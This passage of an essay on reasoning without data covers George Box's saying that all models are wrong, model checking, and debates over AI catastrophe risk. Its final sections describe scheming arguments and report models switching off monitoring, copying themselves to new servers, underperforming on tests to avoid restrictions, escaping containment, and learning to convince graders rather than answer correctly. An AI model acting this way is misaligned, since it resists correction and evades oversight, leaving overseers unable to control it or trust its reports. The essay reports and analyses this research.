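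Yudkowsky also notes that engineers could plot the path of the first moon rocket before its launch. This is a good example of reasoning about something that had never happened, but the laws of motion behind the calculation had passed centuries of tests on other objects. A founder's theory about customers has no such record. Yudkowsky concedes that most people who try this kind of reasoning will do it badly, but he would rather see twenty people fail before one learns how than have nobody learn.

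He proposes making predictions in advance as a safeguard. When people told him that only experiments could settle a question about AI, he asked to see the design and predict the result before the experiment was run. Some thought he wanted to avoid the experiment, but he wanted the result to count against his theory if his prediction was wrong. This seems to be the most useful idea in the essay, but one of his own examples doesn't meet the standard. He told another founder that he could have predicted that a certain group of users would reject an early product, but he said so after they had rejected it.

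One successful prediction is weak evidence that a person has a good theory. Suppose someone with a good theory answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and someone with no insight answers half correctly. The person with the theory is only 1.6 times as likely to get a single question right, but about seven times as likely to get eight out of ten right. DellaVigna and Pope found that such records help in practice. They used accuracy on some forecasts, together with measures of effort and confidence, to pick out the most promising fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students. This group did 15% better than the academic experts on other forecasts. Academic rank and number of citations had not helped identify good forecasters. People can build such a record by forecasting gym visits but not human extinction, because it requires many questions whose answers arrive soon enough to score.

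## George Box and the saying that all models are wrong

Newton's laws of motion, which engineers used to send the first rockets to the moon, are strictly speaking false. Physicists had replaced them with relativity half a century earlier, but the errors were far too small to make a rocket miss. People often sum up such cases with a saying of the British statistician George Box (1919–2013), "All models are wrong, but some are useful." People now also use the saying to defend all sorts of models, including ones that nobody has tested, although Box used it while explaining how to test models.

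### Where the wording comes from

Box worked for a chemical company before he became an academic, and he wrote largely for people who run experiments. *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?*, by Rick Wicklin of the software company SAS, traces the wording through Box's publications. "All models are wrong" appears twice in his 1976 paper *Science and Statistics*, without "but some are useful." Box did write there that people who apply mathematics to the world make assumptions they know are false but think may be useful. Nature contains no exactly straight line and no exactly normal (bell-shaped) distribution, but statisticians who assume them often get answers close to the truth.

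The full saying first appeared as a section heading in Box (1979), *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, a paper he had presented at an army workshop the year before. He and Norman Draper repeated it in a 1987 textbook, *Empirical Model-Building and Response Surfaces*, to justify using a simple formula in place of an unknown curve. *All models are wrong, but some are useful* (2024), a collection of Box's remarks, attributes to the same book a more practical version, about how wrong models have to be before they stop being useful. Wicklin could not find that sentence on the page websites cite for it.

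The idea predates Box's saying. Fricker and Woodall (2016), in a letter to the magazine *Significance*, quote a 1939 book in which the engineer Walter Shewhart called any model of a molecule an incomplete but useful picture. They also point out that Box's 1979 section is about *simple* models. He said it would be remarkable if a simple model represented a real system exactly, which is a narrower claim than "all models are wrong".

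One lesson Box drew in 1976 was that elaboration will not make a model correct, so scientists should look for simple descriptions. His 1979 paper illustrates this with an analyst who assumes that measurement errors follow a normal curve. Somebody objects that large errors may be more common than the curve implies, so the analyst adds an adjustable number to allow for them. But the errors might also be lopsided, or each might resemble the one before, and the list of possible objections has no end. The analyst has to estimate every added number from the same data, which makes the estimates less precise.

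The other lesson was to worry about what is "importantly wrong" and not to fuss over mice when there are tigers about. If an analyst averages 100 measurements, a moderately lopsided distribution hardly affects the margin of error. But if each measurement has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, the true margin is typically about 1.7 times what the usual formula gives.

The same assumption can be harmless in one set of data and serious in another. The usual way of fitting a formula assumes that there is no chance that a run was botched. Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, describes two experiments with the same design, which he and a colleague reanalysed assuming that each run had a small chance of being bad. A chance of one in 200 was enough to change the estimates a lot in the experiment that seemed to contain a bad reading, but it made hardly any difference in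 the other.

### Carbon dioxide in large and small containers

Box's own example of a useful wrong model was the ideal gas law, PV = nRT. Here P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas in moles (about 6 × 10²³ molecules each), T the temperature above absolute zero and R a constant. The law treats molecules as points that take up no room and do not attract one another. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals corrected for both:

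P = nRT/(V − nb) − an²/V²

The number b accounts for the space that molecules take up, and a accounts for the attraction between them. Chemists estimate both from measurements of each gas. For carbon dioxide, b is about 0.043 litres per mole and a is about 3.64 bar × litres² per mole². The table compares the two equations for one mole at 300 K, or 27°C.

| Volume (litres) | Pressure by the ideal gas law (bar) | Pressure by van der Waals's equation (bar) | Ideal law too high by |
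|---|---|---|---|
| 24.9 | 1.002 | 0.998 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 4.99 | 4.89 | 2% |
| 1 | 24.9 | 22.4 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 49.9 | 40.0 | 25% |

In the largest container, the error would not matter for most purposes. In the smallest, someone who used the ideal gas law to calculate the amount of gas from a pressure reading of 40 bar would get 0.8 moles instead of 1.

Knowing why the ideal gas law is false helps people decide where to use it, but knowing only that it is false doesn't, because it is false in all four containers. The molecules take up 0.2% of the largest container and more than 8% of the smallest, and attraction matters more when they are closer together. A person who understands this can predict, without measuring anything, that the law will be very accurate for a thin enough gas. But to know whether the error at half a litre is 2% or 25%, they need a and b, which come from measurement.

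Van der Waals's equation is a model too. At 0.06 litres per mole and 300 K, carbon dioxide is a liquid, and the equation gives a pressure of about 430 bar, roughly five times the real pressure.

### Fisher's wheat and the critic's job

*Science and Statistics* began as a lecture in memory of Ronald Fisher, who invented many of the standard methods of statistics. Box presented him as an example of a good modeller. In 1919 Fisher went to work at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station north of London. On its Broadbalk field, thirteen plots of wheat had each been given their own treatment, repeated every year since 1852, some with plenty of manure or fertiliser and some with little or none.

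In a 1921 paper, Fisher separated the changes in yield into a steady decline, slower rises and falls over decades, and year-to-year differences. Loss of nutrients from the soil could explain a steady decline on the poorly fed plots, but not the slow rises and falls, which also occurred on plots that got plenty of manure. Fisher suspected that weeds caused those. He attributed much of the remaining yearly variation to weather, and in 1924 he published a study of how rain at different times of the year had affected the same plots.

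Box thought that analysts should play two roles in turn. An analyst starts as the model's sponsor, assuming for the time being that it is true and getting the best estimates from it. Then the analyst becomes its critic and examines the residuals, which are the differences between the model's figures and the observations. If the residuals contain a pattern, the model has missed something. At Broadbalk, what was left after allowing for the soil pointed to weeds, and what was left after that pointed to the weather. (People can see patterns in almost any set of numbers, so the critic also has to check that a pattern is more than chance.)

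The critic's findings lead to a new model, which suggests what data to collect next. Box thought this cycle of theory and practice could make up for a bad start. If ten competent teams studied the same problem, they would begin with different ideas about which variables mattered, but could still end up with similar conclusions. He advised spending no more than a quarter of the time and money on the first experiment, because that is when people know least about the problem. In *Articles and Reports by George E.P. Box*, he also gave the example of the Wright brothers. Over several years, they ran hundreds of experiments, first with a kite and later with gliders, and found that the accepted formula for the lift of a wing was wrong. They then built a wind tunnel and used it to correct the formula.

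Box thought everyday thinking works in a similar way. He wrote in 1982 that people would wake up helpless if they lost their memories every night, because they keep their past experience as models, some well established and others barely begun. This supports the view that even armchair arguments draw on experience, but it also means that the quality of an argument depends on how often the arguer has had to correct the model behind it.

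### Would the data be surprising if the model were right?

Box gave the two roles a mathematical form in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). The sponsor's job is estimation, which Bayes' rule does well. But Bayes' rule assumes that the model and the prior are right, so it cannot by itself show that they are wrong. To criticize them, Box calculated how surprising the data would be if both were right.

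In his 1982 paper, Box works through a case similar to the doctor's in the discussion of the lupus drug. An analyst expects a treatment to succeed about 20% of the time, with a prior equivalent to 4 past successes and 16 past failures. Before treating ten new patients, the analyst can calculate the probability of each possible number of successes.

- With three successes, nothing looks wrong. Results at least as improbable as this one would occur about half the time. (Box gives 42%, but his formula gives 49%.)
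- With eight successes, something probably is wrong. Results at least as improbable would occur only about once in 760 trials.

In the second case, Bayes' rule still produces an estimate of 40% (12 successes in 30), although the prior suggested 20% and the new patients suggested 80%. Box would have the analyst stop and ask whether the prior came from the wrong kind of patient or whether somebody recorded the results incorrectly. In *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, Bailey and Box (1980) recommend estimating only after this check has failed to discredit the model.

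The check is especially useful when somebody is too sure of a model. Suppose a person is certain that a five-sided top is balanced, so that each side has a 20% chance of coming up. If one side comes up eight times in ten spins, Bayes' rule still leaves its probability at 20%, because no data can change a belief held with certainty. But a balanced top would do this only about once in 13,000 sets of ten spins, so there is good reason to examine the top.

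Comparing several models doesn't remove the need for the check. In another of Box's examples, an analyst compares three models and finds that the third has a probability of 99.8% given the data. Unknown to the analyst, a fourth model is a thousand times more probable than the other three together. If the analyst had included it, the third model's probability would have been about 0.1%. Looking at what the third model failed to explain could have exposed the problem and perhaps suggested the fourth.

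With few data, though, the check is weak, and passing it gives little support to the model. If the analyst with the 20% prior had treated only two patients, the most surprising possible result would be two successes, which would still happen about once in 21 such trials.

### The objections of Cox and van der Laan

The statistician David Cox objected to the saying in a comment on Chatfield (1995), *Model Uncertainty, Data Mining and Statistical Inference*, which criticised analysts for estimating as if they already knew the right form of model. Cox replied that it was not helpful "just to say that all models are wrong", because the word "model" already implies simplification. Scientists build idealised descriptions to capture the important and stable features of something, and he thought statistical models were no different.

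Mayo (2019), a philosopher of statistics, takes up Cox's objection in *Excerpt from Excursion 4 Tour IV*. She argues that a claim about a model, rather than the model itself, can be true or false, for instance the claim that the model represents something correctly in some respect or to some degree. A true claim of this kind is that, at 300 K, the ideal gas law gives the pressure of a mole of carbon dioxide to within 1% in any container of 24.9 litres or more.

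An argument with a false premise is unsound, so any argument that assumes a model is exactly right is unsound. But someone who knows how large the model's error is when calculating a pressure can use the claim about 1% as the premise instead. The argument can then be sound, with a conclusion that is correct to within 1%.

The best reply to Cox is that people forget what the word "model" implies. Chatfield complained that they calculate their uncertainty as if the form of the model were certain. A blunt reminder may help them, but it gives no guidance on what to do next. Thad Tarpey reversed the saying in a 2009 talk, *All Models are Right, Most are Useless*. He argued that a model is only a way of getting information out of data, and that it fails if the approximation is poor or misleading.

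Mark van der Laan, a statistician at Berkeley, made a more serious objection in *Statistics as a Science, Not an Art* (van der Laan, 2015). He called the saying "complete nonsense" and blamed it for bad practice. He defines a statistical model as the set of probability distributions that the data might have come from. A model that makes no assumptions includes them all, so it is always true. Researchers can then rule out possibilities using what they know, for instance that doctors chose a treatment based on a few recorded facts. Instead, he wrote, statisticians pick a convenient formula that everybody knows is false and quote Box as an excuse. Two leading statisticians can therefore get quite different answers from the same data. He compared this practice to sending astronauts to Mars based on simplifying assumptions that the engineers know are false.

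In a small example similar to one he gives, the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4) lie on a curve. The best-fitting straight line has a slope of 2 if all three points count equally, close to 1 if the first two count for much more, and close to 3 if the last two do. Researchers who report "the slope" may therefore be answering different questions without knowing it, and more data will not make their answers agree if they keep using different weights.

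Two statisticians replied in letters. Lavine (2015), in *In Response to ‘Statistics as a Science, Not an Art’*, described a large set of measurements of the carbon that soil gives off in a Massachusetts forest. The study area had no clear boundary, nobody had sampled it at random, and the researchers wanted to learn about soil in general. Lavine thought that there was no true model, but that it was worth knowing that the logarithm of the carbon flow rose almost linearly with soil temperature. Christopher Tong discussed the spacecraft. Newton's laws are false according to relativity and quantum theory, but engineers use them to design the systems that keep a craft from tumbling because the more accurate theories would make the calculation hopelessly complicated.

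Van der Laan answered that Newton's laws fit the data extremely well, unlike the formulas he sees in medical research. He did not object to a simple formula as a summary, as long as the analysis also allowed for the formula being wrong. Aitkin's *Comment on ‘Statistics as a Science, not an Art’* supported part of van der Laan's case by noting that exactly true models exist. People always round their measurements, so the values in a finite population come from a finite list. A model that gives each value its own proportion is therefore true without any assumptions.

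Van der Laan is right that not every statistical model is wrong in his sense, and his advice to find out how the data arose is good. But a model can be true because it leaves almost everything open. "The pressure of a gas depends in some way on its volume" is true, but useless to someone who needs to know the pressure at a volume nobody has tried. The less data there is, the less a model without assumptions can add to it. Van der Laan accepts this. He thinks researchers who have measured the activity of a person's genes only once, and who know little about how genes affect each other, should say so rather than pretend that the genes are independent to get an answer. That is a reasonable rule for a scientific report, but people sometimes have to decide anyway, and then they will use some assumption whether or not they write it down.

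### What the saying can do for an untested model

In an argument, people usually quote the saying after somebody objects that a model leaves something out. It is a fair reply, because every model leaves something out and the critic needs to explain why this omission matters, but it gives no reason to believe the model. The Strategy Bridge's *Right, Wrong, & Relevant* says that most people who quote Box stress the first half, as an excuse for a wrong model. In the second half, Box claims only that *some* models are useful, and his way of finding out which was to use them and compare the results with data. The ideal gas law had passed that test many times before he chose it as an example.

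The saying also can't help anyone choose between two untested models. Forum users disagreed about whether the mildest members or the most committed would leave effective altruism after FTX. Both accounts are simplifications, so both are wrong in Box's sense, and either could be the useful one.

In *Bayesian Model Selection and Model Averaging*, Wasserman (2000) says that comparing models makes sense even if all of them are wrong, as with Newton's physics and relativity. But he hopes that at least one is approximately right, and he tells analysts to check the residuals in case all the models are badly wrong, which nobody in the forum thread could do because they had no residuals.

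The saying also doesn't make a false premise harmless. Spock treated a sleeping baby as if it were an unconscious adult lying on their back, and his advice depended on the part of this simplified model that was false. Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, argues that many of the best scientific models can't be separated into false parts and the parts that their conclusions depend on, because the distortions run through the whole model. If Rice is right, defenders of an untested model can't simply assert that its errors are in the parts that don't matter.

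The word "useful" is also a problem, because a model can be useful merely by persuading people. A reader of the exchange between van der Laan and his critics recalled a court case about racial discrimination in hiring. The plaintiffs' expert used simple graphs, while the employer's expert used a regression with more than 50 adjustable numbers. The judge said he understood the first expert but not the second, and found for the plaintiffs. The simple model was useful to the plaintiffs, but the verdict doesn't show that it was more accurate. A vivid model of why groups become fanatical can be useful in the same way, because it is easy to remember and persuasive.

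Box's second lesson helps more than his slogan when evidence is thin. Before there are any data, a person can look for omissions that would reverse a model's conclusion and estimate how large they would have to be. The simplest model of evaporative cooling assumes that the members who stay do not change. In the earlier example of five members, the average rises by one point when the mildest member leaves. If the same shock lowers each remaining member's fervour by more than one point, the group ends up milder than before. A scandal large enough to drive people out might well do that, so this omission is closer to one of Box's tigers than to one of his mice. The exact scores of the members who stay matter much less, because the average rises whenever the person who leaves was below it and the others do not change.

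Anyone could have made this calculation in December 2022. It would have given researchers a reason to ask members how committed they felt before and after the collapse, as well as counting who left. Following Box's method, they would then use the answers to correct the model and repeat the process. Box admitted that this can be slow. When manufacturers test how paint withstands the weather, each round takes five to ten years.

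## The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe

Box's method relies on results that can show a model is wrong. For the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, the clearest result would be the catastrophe itself, and until it happens, believers can say it is still to come. Unlike with gym programmes, there are also no close past cases to compare, so people on both sides openly ask whether argument alone is enough.

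*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review for governments that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes one feared outcome, loss of control, in which AI systems would operate outside anyone's control and people would have no clear way to regain it. For this to happen, the systems would need both the ability and the tendency to undermine human control, and people would have to use them where they had the opportunity to do so. Some experts think this could end in human extinction. Others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

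### A complaint about stories, models and benchmarks

In January 2026 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum posted *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*. It criticised people who expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, will arrive within a few years. The complaint resembled that of the organiser who left LessWrong in 2015. The author wanted evidence in the narrow sense, meaning studies that had survived wide scrutiny and replication.

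One of the post's three targets was arguing by story, as in *AI 2027*, a fictional account of the next few years by a group of forecasters, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In one of the book's parables, a king threatens to execute any alchemist who tries and fails to turn lead into gold, along with the alchemist's whole village, and many try anyway. The forum author took the gold to stand for AGI, which nobody would manage to build, but in the book it stands for making AI safe. A story that supports opposite conclusions so easily is not much use as proof. *AI 2027* is a little different because it gives dates for its predictions, so readers can check them as those dates pass.

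The post also criticised improvised forecasting models. In the author's city, politicians who want a railway produce a hopeful forecast and their opponents produce a gloomy one by changing how many drivers they expect to switch to the train. The author thought that the models behind *AI 2027* had the same weakness and that lay readers should distrust any improvised model without academic support. The first person to reply pointed out that the post named no specific fault in those models and relied on two blog posts that criticised them. The author answered that the post was about improvised models in general. But the railway example shows only that somebody should check a model's inputs, and it can't show that a particular forecast is wrong.

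Last, the author objected to using evidence for one thing as evidence for another. Many people who expect AGI soon cite METR, an organisation that measures how long a programming task AI can complete. The author replied that computers can check code automatically, which makes it unusually easy to train AI to write it, so rapid progress there was "in no way evidence for progress in other domains". Norton's question about bismuth and wax applies here too. By the end of the year, AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and was forecasting the results of social experiments better than a guess of no effect. The refutation fits the author's explanation, because computers can also check proofs, but the forecasts fit it less well, so "in no way" now looks too strong.

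### Is partial evidence enough to act on?

The longest exchange under the post was with a commenter who agreed that people often oversell the case for short timelines, but said that METR's measurements were still evidence, though not strong evidence, and that a study can fall well short of rigorous without being pseudoscience. The author replied that a creationist could call the existence of life "limited evidence" for a designer, so evidence has to meet a minimum standard. Bayes' rule doesn't need such a standard, because weak evidence barely changes the odds, whatever anyone calls it.

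The commenter also argued that doing nothing is a decision, and that a government or donor who waits for better studies makes it without rigorous evidence too. The author had a good answer, which was that donors who don't spend money on AI can give it to a cause whose benefits are well established instead of leaving it in the bank. The commenter replied that well-established benefits aren't necessarily larger. A share that will almost certainly return between 1% and 2% is safer than one that could return anything from 0 to 10%, but it's probably not a better investment.

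Another participant offered a rule of thumb. Donors tend to pick whichever cause has the highest estimate, which has often just been lucky, like the top programme in a megastudy. So if one cause's benefits are ten times as certain as another's, donors should divide the uncertain estimate by 100. The usual correction is

corrected estimate = estimate × s² ÷ (s² + e²)

where s is how widely causes really differ in value, e is the typical error of the estimate, and both estimates are measured from the value of an average cause. Suppose that s is 10.

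| Typical errors of the two estimates | Share of the better estimate that survives | Share of the worse estimate that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 99% | 50% |
| 10 and 100 | 50% | 1% |
| 100 and 1,000 | 1% | 0.01% |

The worse estimate always has ten times the error of the better one, but its relative penalty ranges from a factor of two to 100. The rule of thumb is right only when even the better estimate is almost worthless. If the benefits of malaria nets are known to within a small error, an AI project whose estimated benefit is three times as large could still be the better choice after correction. Nobody in the thread suggested values for s or e. The commenter conceded that people who want to spend money on AI risk often ignore the possibility that their projects will fail or do harm.

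Much of the thread was about the word "scientific". *Don't accuse your interlocutor of making arguments that aren’t rooted in evidence* (TFD, 2026) suggests that this usually happens when somebody makes that accusation. It recommends saying instead that the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, or that the theory is wrong, so that the other person has something definite to answer.

### The evidence dilemma

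The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The 2026 edition makes no policy recommendations. A passage on the dilemma in an earlier edition also describes a choice, but it alarmed the forum author, who read it as permission to make policy without proper evidence.

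AI changes from month to month, but evidence about its dangers arrives slowly. Developers keep much of what they know private. Tests before release are a poor guide to what happens afterwards, and some models can now detect when they are being tested. In July 2026 the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in its *Preliminary Report* that by the time governments have clear evidence, they may have missed their chance to act.

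We also can't learn much about the risk from the fact that no catastrophe has happened yet. If the chance of one were 1% a year, there would still be about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. After those nine successes, someone who had started from the flat prior used earlier for the doctor's patients would still have put the chance of failure on the next flight at one in eleven.

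Casper and colleagues think that if policymakers wait for evidence, they will systematically neglect some dangers. Researchers study what is easy to measure and what has already happened, and many of them work for AI companies or take their money. The demand for more evidence also has a bad history. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and industries later said similar things about acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. But the danger was real in all these cases. A fair count would also include feared dangers that never materialized, and Casper and colleagues don't offer one.

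The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) describes how, in the early days of steam trains, the authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the much greater danger of exploding boilers. It asks whether governments will make a similar mistake with AI, and argues that not acting is itself a decision. A critic could use the same example to reply that the authorities acted on a plausible argument without data and picked the wrong danger.

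### How much evidence a measure needs

Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is the first kind of rule, and requiring companies to print nutrition facts is the second. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to introduce reporting rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. Their list of 15 goals includes registering the most advanced models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

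A little arithmetic supports the distinction. A measure is worth its cost if the probability of the harm is greater than

cost ÷ (size of the harm × share of the harm that the measure would prevent)

Suppose that a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, and that either of two measures would prevent half of it. A reporting rule that costs one unit is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.2%. A ban that costs 200 units is worthwhile only above 40%. An argument can therefore be good enough to justify the rule and much too weak to justify the ban. (Reporting rules alone would probably prevent far less than half, which raises the first figure.)

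Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are among the best-known critics of acting on speculative risks. Casper and colleagues quote them as saying that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from AGI "is not meaningful", because there are no past data to check such estimates against. The lack of past data can't be the whole reason, since the planners of the first moon flight had no earlier moon flights to learn from either. They could rely on the laws of motion, but researchers have no comparable agreement about what will determine the behaviour of future AI.

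Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they say that drastic measures could make things much worse. They prefer resilience, meaning defences spread across society. In the institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they object that restricting who can have advanced AI relies on a single barrier holding.

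An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, has the same problem. It recommends choosing the policy with the best worst case, which would mean that governments should regulate AI now if doing so reduces a "meaningful catastrophic risk". But people disagree about whether the risk is meaningful, and if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, some kinds of regulation have terrible worst cases too.

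Researchers disagree less about measures that produce evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a leading aim. Rishi Bommasani led a paper that asks for a high standard of evidence before governments commit to far-reaching policies. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, he says that policy should speed up the search for evidence, so that a lack of it does not paralyse governments. Casper and colleagues find the paper's proposals too vague, but they could hardly object to that aim.

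### Testing the counting argument on handwriting

When nobody can observe an event, people can still test the reasoning about it by applying the same reasoning to something they already know. Electric charge served this purpose for Galileo's stones. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers, did it in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) for an argument about scheming. A scheming AI system behaves well during training because this will help it gain power later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had examined the argument at length in *Scheming AIs* (2023). In outline, it goes like this:

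1. Developers train a system by rewarding good behaviour, and systems with many different goals could earn the reward.
2. Only a few of those goals would make a system behave well for the reasons its developers intended.
3. A system with almost any other long-term goal could behave well as a means to that goal, by scheming.
4. So most of the goals that fit the training would make the system a schemer.
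5. So training will probably produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope applied the step from 4 to 5 to ordinary neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI. Suppose a network has learned to label thousands of handwritten digits correctly and now has to label 10,000 new ones. There are 10^10,000 ways to label the new digits, all consistent with what the network did in training, and only one is entirely correct. If every way were equally likely, we would expect the network to get about 10% right, no better than guessing. But even fairly simple networks get more than 98% right on a standard set of such digits. Counting possibilities and treating them all as equally likely therefore gives a badly wrong answer here, so there would have to be some further reason to trust this method for scheming.

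Defenders replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, argued that one should count the ways of building a system that produces the behaviour, which gives more weight to simple rules. If programs were written by tossing a coin for each binary digit, or bit, every extra bit would halve the chance of getting a particular program. If it takes 30 more bits to add one exception to the correct rule for reading digits, a program with that exception is about a billion times less likely than the rule alone. Each of the 10,000 digits has nine wrong labels, so there are 90,000 possible single exceptions, but together they are still about 12,000 times less likely than the rule. This way of counting correctly predicts that networks can handle new cases.

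The repaired argument's prediction about scheming depends on whether a schemer is simpler to specify than an honest system. Hubinger thinks a schemer may be simpler, because it can have a very simple goal and work out for itself how to behave in training. Belrose and Pope doubt that networks have a separate part that contains a goal. Nobody knows how to measure this simplicity in an advanced system. The simple version of the argument failed the test, and the repaired version relies on a premise about simplicity that its defenders can't yet support.

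Carlsmith relied more on a looser version of the argument, in which the many possible routes to scheming are a reason to take scheming seriously but not to treat every goal as equally likely. This version passes the handwriting test, mostly because it predicts so little. Belrose and Pope then estimated the chance that scheming would arise by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less. Some readers who agreed with them about the counting argument pointed out that refuting one argument for scheming can't justify a figure that low.

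Another argument for worrying about deception does not involve counting. People who grade an AI system's answers make mistakes, so training can reward answers that merely look right. Researchers can test this argument directly. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, human feedback made a system better at convincing people that its answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. In another, a game-playing program learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the old place. Neither program was scheming, but both had learned something other than what their developers wanted. Part of premise 1 is that this can happen.

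### Four months of persuasion

If good arguments could settle the question, we might expect people who spent months exchanging them to agree more at the end. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, tested this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2023) reports the results. The 169 participants included 80 experts, among them specialists in AI, nuclear war and disease, and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests.

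Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams drawn from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant questions they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. They also gave prizes for persuasive explanations. In the final forecasts, a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

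| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert (for AI, specialists in AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

Neither group had persuaded the other much. By Bayes' rule, a new argument should shift everyone who accepts its reasoning in the same direction, even if they started far apart. So either the participants had already heard most of the arguments, or each side found the other's unconvincing. The gap may also matter less than it seems, because both groups' median forecasts of an AI catastrophe support the same decisions in the earlier example. Both are above the 0.2% that justifies the reporting rule and far below the 40% that justifies the ban.

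The participants also answered questions about the near future, and in 2025 the institute scored the forecasts that could be checked by then. Overall, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in some climate technologies and underestimated progress in AI, where the superforecasters were further off. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what AI achieved by the summer of 2025.

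| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Faster general progress than expected could produce all four of these results, so they are not independent. If they were, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. The Olympiad result alone favours it by less than 4 to 1, and the true weight of the four together is probably somewhere between those figures.

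These results bear on how soon AI will have dangerous abilities, and much less on whether it will use them. How far they should raise a forecast of catastrophe depends on the reasons for that forecast. Suppose a superforecaster had said 2% because they gave rapid progress a 10% chance and thought it would then have a 20% chance of leading to catastrophe. If they now accept that progress is rapid, they should say 20%. Another who said 2% because they expected people to notice the danger and respond could reasonably stay close to 2%. The institute found no clear link between how accurate people's near-term forecasts had been and how worried they were about 2100, so the scores don't identify a group whose long-range forecasts deserve more trust.

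### What theorists predicted about goal-seeking systems

Some of the theory behind the fear is old enough to compare with what AI systems have since done. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro considered a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The robot can't win if it is switched off, and it can win more often with more computing power. So unless its designers took special care, he argued, it would resist being switched off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that the same intermediate steps, including staying in existence and keeping one's goals unchanged, are useful for very different goals. He also thought that an AI system might behave well while weak, or fail tests on purpose, to avoid alarming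 the people in charge.

Readers can check much of this reasoning without data, because they can work out for themselves that a system pursuing almost any goal will usually do better if it keeps running. But whether developers would build systems that pursue goals so persistently was a question of fact, and neither writer could look up the answer.

Bengio and colleagues report that in laboratory tests before December 2025, models switched off simulated monitoring, copied code to new servers after researchers told them it was their own, and did worse than usual on tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. These attempts were crude and usually failed or were detected. By September 2026 companies were dealing with incidents outside such tests, and *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* describes AI agents that had escaped containment, tried to avoid detection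 and launched cyberattacks.

People who fear a catastrophe see this as a striking success for the theory. Omohundro and Bostrom published their predictions before any such system existed, so they can't have picked their examples afterwards, as Yudkowsky could have done with his three groups. Sceptics answer that researchers designed many of the laboratory tests to provoke this behaviour, sometimes by telling a model to reach its goal "at all costs". They can add that, by Bengio's own account, the agents escaped to cheat on tasks people had given them, which is very different from trying to take power. But Omohundro's argument covers that case too, since his example was a robot whose only goal was to win at chess.

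A harder objection for the theorists is that a language model might resist its makers because it has learned to imitate the machines described in its training data, which includes decades of stories and essays on the subject, including Omohundro's and Bostrom's. If so, the behaviour could be just as dangerous, but it would be much weaker evidence that any system with a goal will develop it. Researchers could test this by comparing models trained with and without those texts, and both sides could write down beforehand how much difference they expect.
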